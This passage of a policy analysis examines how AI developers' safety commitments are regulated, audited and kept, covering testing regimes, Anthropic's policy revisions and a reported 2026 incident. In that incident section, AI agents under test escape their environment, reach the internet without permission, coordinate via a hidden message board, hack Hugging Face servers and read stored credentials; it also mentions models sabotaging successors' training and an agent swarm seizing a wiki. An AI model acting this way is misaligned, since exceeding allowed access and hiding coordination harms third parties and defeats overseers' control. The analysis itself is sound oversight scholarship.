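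The model fits AI less well in two respects. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can risk offending any one of them. If an AI body had six members of equal size, each would provide a sixth of its budget and could threaten to campaign against it. The law also limits how much power a private body can have. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that wanted to block a release would probably need a government agency to confirm the decision, which would slow the process somewhat.

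Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would cover internal deployment, which a test before release would miss. A model able to sabotage its successor's training might do so long before it is released.

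In December Microsoft called for mandatory government testing. This would stop developers from refusing to hand over a model, as Anthropic did with Britain's AISI. But unless the law also specifies which results prevent a release, a developer could submit a model, get an alarming report and release it anyway.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can block a release | On what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
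| Joint Commitment | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | Nobody outside the company | Whether the controls work as the company intended |
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | Unpublished |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer and external evaluators. The Commission can also test | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The risk must be acceptable under criteria the developer sets and the Commission can question |
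| SB 53 | The developer, with third parties if it wishes | Nobody | The developer's own framework |
| Body modelled on FINRA | The body's examiners | The body, probably with government review | Rules the body writes under government supervision |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government, which could also block training | Mandatory risk assessments |
| Mandatory testing, as Microsoft wants | The government | Depends on what the law adds to the duty to test | Would need a published pass mark to bind anyone |

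Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball and by Rugaber and colleagues, would combine regulation with "robust legal liability" and changes to the competitive race. An advantage of liability is that officials don't have to design tests. Developers who expect to pay for the harm their models cause have reason to commission good tests themselves. The threat works best for harm that a company can afford. OpenAI's framework deals with disasters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company that would go bankrupt after the first $50 billion has no financial reason to worry about the rest, so for the worst risks someone has to act before the harm occurs.

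### Capture, secrecy and delay

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that large companies ask for expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. If a full round of testing cost $5 million, a company with $40 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while one with $50 million would spend a tenth of its revenue. California addresses this by exempting developers below a revenue limit from most of the duties. But a small company could still train a dangerous model, and it might be fairer for the government to pay for small developers' tests.

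Capture can also mean that companies get rules too weak to change anything. In that sense, the objection applies more to the Joint Commitment than to Amodei's plan, because a signatory drafted the text, the companies set their own standards and their trade association handles the correspondence. A law with published standards and an outside tester would at least let smaller companies and the public argue about the rules before they took effect.

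The reasonable case for keeping test questions secret doesn't justify keeping the framework unpublished. Without revealing any questions, the government could announce which models it covers, which dangers it tests for, who makes the decision and how a developer can appeal. It could also publish one line for each model, stating whether the agencies had tested it and for how long.

The objection that matters most to the administration is delay. Trump has promised never to "stifle" the technology and sees a race with China in which there is no second place. Waiting would put a developer at a real but limited disadvantage. If effective computing power grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a rival that kept going would gain about 20 percent during a 30-day wait and about 70 percent during a 90-day one. But a developer's staff can do other work while a model awaits release, and the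 developer can shorten the wait by letting testers start while it is still running its own evaluations. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would slow a developer more, because it would have to do without its best research tool.

A law would also need a rule for when the government misses its testing deadline. Any agency can run short of staff or have to suspend its work, as AISI did in the summer of 2026. Allowing a model to go on sale as soon as the deadline passes would let a government that dislikes testing undermine the law by underfunding the agency. But if the model must wait until the agency is ready, one understaffed office can delay the whole industry. One compromise would be to let the developer release the model to vetted customers at the deadline, and to everyone once the agency has finished or has used up one fixed extension.

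## Whether commitments have been kept

A developer breaks a conditional commitment if the condition is met and it doesn't do what it promised. Outsiders can rarely check both. They may notice that no review has appeared, for instance, without knowing whether the developer had privately concluded that a model crossed the threshold. Most commitments concern the precautions a developer takes rather than the result, so a serious accident is not necessarily a breach.

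| What happens | What an outsider can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The company skips a promised action | That no review or safety analysis appears | Whether the condition was met |
| A report comes late | The publication date, and the deadline if there is one | When the company finished the work |
| A model goes on sale before testing ends | The release date, and sometimes the dates of outside tests | Which internal tests were unfinished |
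| The company rewrites a rule shortly before it would apply | Both texts and their dates | When the company learned that it would not meet the old rule |

A late report is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can check whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report within six months of the last one. It is much harder to prove that a company released a model before it finished testing, because the company can stop whenever it likes and call the tests finished, unless it promised a minimum amount of testing. Rewriting a commitment is not strictly a breach, since the company still follows the text in force at the time, but the effect may be the same for someone who relied on the old text.

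### What companies disclosed about their 2023 promises

The 2023 White House commitments included no way to check whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this using public documents. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models by attacking them, and scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. Their scores matched for 76 percent of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest.

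The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. This table shows the six highest scorers and the lowest:

| Company | All 30 indicators | Outside testing | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Google | 77% | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Microsoft | 73% | No | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | 67% | No | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 0 of 3 |
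| Apple | 13% | No | 0 of 3 |

Eight of the 16 companies got the point for outside testing, but only Anthropic and OpenAI also showed that their testing covered every kind of risk listed in the commitments. Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Its three indicators were a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, scores zero in the first count and full marks in the second. Among the companies in the table, only Anthropic got credit for an insider-threat programme, and it got none for limiting access.

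The overall percentages are a poor measure of testing and security before release. All indicators count equally, so a company could fail the one on outside testing and all three on model weight security and still score 26 out of 30, or 87 percent, which is higher than OpenAI's score. Companies also got points for commitments that hardly applied to them. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, partly because several companies had no models that generated either.

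A bigger limitation is that the study measures what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence. This is quite likely for security, where details can help attackers. The companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. A score of zero therefore means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence.

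A high score can also be misleading. OpenAI got full marks for testing in a year when, according to the Sun Journal, some of its safety staff felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o. The article, which relied on three anonymous sources, said the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. Even if OpenAI had confirmed all of this, its score would not have changed, because the researchers used only what companies said about themselves.

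Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. They praise a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page helps, but the company chooses the wording. Anthropic writes there that it has worked with several independent organisations on external evaluations, including AISI in Britain. That remains true even though Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. A list of which organisation tested which model, and when, would have shown that AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

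### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

Until then the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Critics pointed out that this seemed to cover any employee with some access to the systems that process the weights. They could not tell how many people that was, but if it was a large share of the technical staff, the change was far from minor.

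Anthropic argued that amateur weapon-makers were more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. Models able to do a junior researcher's work also called for ASL-3, and for these it argued that the danger was sabotage inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft. This second argument is weaker, since a less careful developer or a hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Excluding insiders also weakens the defence against outsiders, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account.

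Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on dates it did not publish. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point before May 14, and its systems met only the narrower standard, it was briefly in breach. It might instead have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up. Outsiders cannot tell which happened.

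When Anthropic announced the new protections, it said it had anticipated at the launch of its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that it might soon need them. It applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model required them. This is good evidence that the policy affected the company's actions, since nobody outside could have forced it to add filters and security measures to a model that might not need them. But if Anthropic had known for months that it might need the protections, it also had months to change the standard, and it is hard to see why it waited to change it until the week before the release.

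Anthropic changed a second commitment before it released Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including the "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was getting close. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the release that the latest policy did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and Obsolete replied that the detailed warning sign evaluations were still missing.

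Anthropic had already announced the change on March 31, seven weeks earlier, in the changelog attached to its policy. It said it dropped the commitment because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The argument is reasonable, and seven weeks' notice is much better than eight days'. But the main version history did not mention that the commitment had been dropped, so readers had to open another document to find out.

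### The months before the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026 that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. By July 20, OpenAI had found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly on July 21, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's models had broken out once before, and a security engineer at the company later told a conference that staff did not realise it had happened again until Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

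The agents had been trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In OpenAI's systems, they read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The internal model was the main one, and promises about releases would not have covered it.

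OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures in response.

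The tests also produced warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside the company's network, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same message board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

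OpenAI conceded in the report that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, quotes an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responding to the account of the emails. He said that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for raising them, and had slowed some of its AI development, but he accepted that it needed to improve faster.

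This was a serious failure, but it is harder to show that OpenAI broke a written promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* lists round-the-clock monitoring of models with High capability among practices it describes as illustrative. OpenAI could argue that the monitoring worked on June 27 and that people misjudged the alert. The two employees thought the monitoring was inadequate, but the framework does not specify how good it has to be. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert or pause the activity, so a breach would be much easier to show. If the rule had applied in June and the alert had counted as top priority, an auditor could have checked a log to see whether staff met the deadline.

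Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models had hacked real systems during tests. In Meta's case and all three that Anthropic had disclosed by then, a testing contractor, Irregular, had wrongly given the models access to the internet. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was working on new standards for safe testing. A company that keeps its promise to use outside testers can therefore create a new danger unless it also checks how they set up their tests.

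### Late reports and delayed releases

In spring 2025, Google DeepMind published the safety report for its flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, several weeks after people could first use the model. Obsolete described the first version of the report, published in April, as light on details. Google had called the early version of the model experimental and planned to publish the report once the model was generally available. A deadline tied to release does little to constrain a company that can decide a model in public use is not yet released.

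The same question may have come up with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. gentic.news describes a dispute about whether Anthropic gave the model to outside users before it published its risk analysis on April 7. This is weak evidence, and the answer probably depends on whether early access for a few selected organisations counts as public deployment. Anthropic could prevent such disputes by stating whether the term covers access for trusted partners.

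Anthropic has admitted to four shortfalls, all from the first year of its policy. One assessment was three days late, though the delay led, if anything, to better tests. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This shortfall could have mattered most of the four, because a model that looks weaker than it is may be judged below a threshold and so not trigger the safeguards. Anthropic believed there was little risk that it had badly underestimated its models.

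Other promises were more clearly kept. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required such a report. OpenAI likewise delayed internal work on Astra in August once it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and released the model only in September.

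However, a developer may hold back a model for reasons other than its commitments. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company holds back a model because a scandal has made release unattractive, that is weak evidence of how it would act under a commitment once attention has moved on. Anthropic's decision to protect Opus 4 is better evidence, because it followed the logic of the policy before anything had gone wrong.

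### How breaches come to light

Most of what outsiders know about these cases came from journalists, the companies' own admissions or, in the Hugging Face case, the victim. The formal checks have produced much less public information.

Anthropic's public log of policy changes up to May 2026 contains no results from the yearly third-party review of procedure. The policy does not require the company to publish them, so a review may still have taken place. But an unpublished review does little to show the public that Anthropic keeps its promises. The company's internal review was more informative, since it found the four shortfalls, which Anthropic published in October 2024 along with the changes it planned to make.

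Anthropic's staff can also report possible breaches. Under version 3.4 of the policy, they can do so anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person who made the report from retaliation, and not to use contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Since early 2026, employees who are unsure whether something is a breach can ask informally. The reporting process is sensibly designed, but the public can't tell how often staff have used it. Even for confirmed breaches that pose a material safety risk, Anthropic says only that it "may" tell the public.

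The board gets quarterly updates on these reports and hears promptly about confirmed breaches that pose a material risk. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the updates. Appointments to the board once fell behind schedule. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Obsolete found only four directors listed in May 2025, and Anthropic had not explained this when the article appeared. At OpenAI, employees said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer made many of the daily security decisions. The two employees who sent the emails had gone to top executives, and by their account nothing changed.

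An employee who has seen that happen may turn to outside evaluators or the press. Doing so became riskier, or at least seemed to, when OpenAI fired three safety staff around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating it from outside. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI found a pattern of misconduct in how all three handled information, but did not disclose the specific violations.

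OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the details. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but it has not done so, and it named METR as one of its pilot assessors in November. Whoever is right about the firings, the remaining employees will tell an evaluator less if they think talking to it could get them fired, however much access the contract allows.

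The press has been the most productive outside check. In September Nolan (2026) described an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. But reporters can't demand documents and learn mainly what someone is willing to leak, so they may well miss breaches at a company whose staff are loyal or afraid.

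In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve its records. On September 9 Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examine internal records, but the two groups called their investigation brief. None of the officials' actions is a finding that OpenAI broke a commitment. Like the lawsuits against the company, the subpoena came only after the harm. It could still reveal what executives knew in May and June, which neither a reporter nor an invited evaluator could force OpenAI to disclose.

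### Revising a promise or quietly ignoring it

A developer that knows it won't keep a promise should say so. Employees, customers and governments can then plan for what the company will do, and competitors won't hold back in the hope that it keeps the promise. An outdated promise can be a problem even if nobody intends to break it. OpenAI, for instance, still had no written Critical standard when it found that Astra might qualify as Critical. Some of the protections it then adopted may have been very good, but outsiders had no written standard to compare them with.

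GovAI made a similar case for candour about Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. The argument is strongest when a company changes a rule well before the rule would restrict it. If the company can loosen a rule in the week it would first take effect, the rule does little to constrain it, however openly the company announces the change. Anthropic objected to Obsolete's suggestion that it could update its commitments at any time, because its board has to approve changes. But the approval requirement did not prevent the revision eight days before Opus 4's release, and the board's agreement does not establish that the change was justified.

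Frequent revision makes this problem more common. Anthropic changed its policy eight times in the 34 months to July 2026, or about once every four months, and five of those changes came in 2026. Developing a frontier model can easily take longer than that, so a model may start training under one version and be released under another. Many of the revisions were small or made the policy stricter, such as the one that let the trust request an outside review, but anyone checking which promises apply to a particular model has to compare several texts.

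A developer could address this by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only after a delay. A looser rule might, for instance, apply only to models whose training starts after the company publishes it. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to protect Opus 4 against the wider group of insiders in May 2025, postpone the release, or announce an exception. It could have made the same argument about jailbreaks and theft, but readers would have known that it was departing from a standard that still applied.

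Companies and their critics will disagree about which changes loosen a rule. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one might look like a retreat, because models that crossed the old threshold no longer cross the new one. Developers also sometimes find mistakes in a rule, and a long delay would force them to keep following a flawed rule. An outside evaluator could decide whether a change loosens the rule, and the company could correct an urgent mistake if it published the reason before the release. Anthropic could still have excluded more insiders from its standard the day after it released Opus 4, but critics would then have had until the next model to object.
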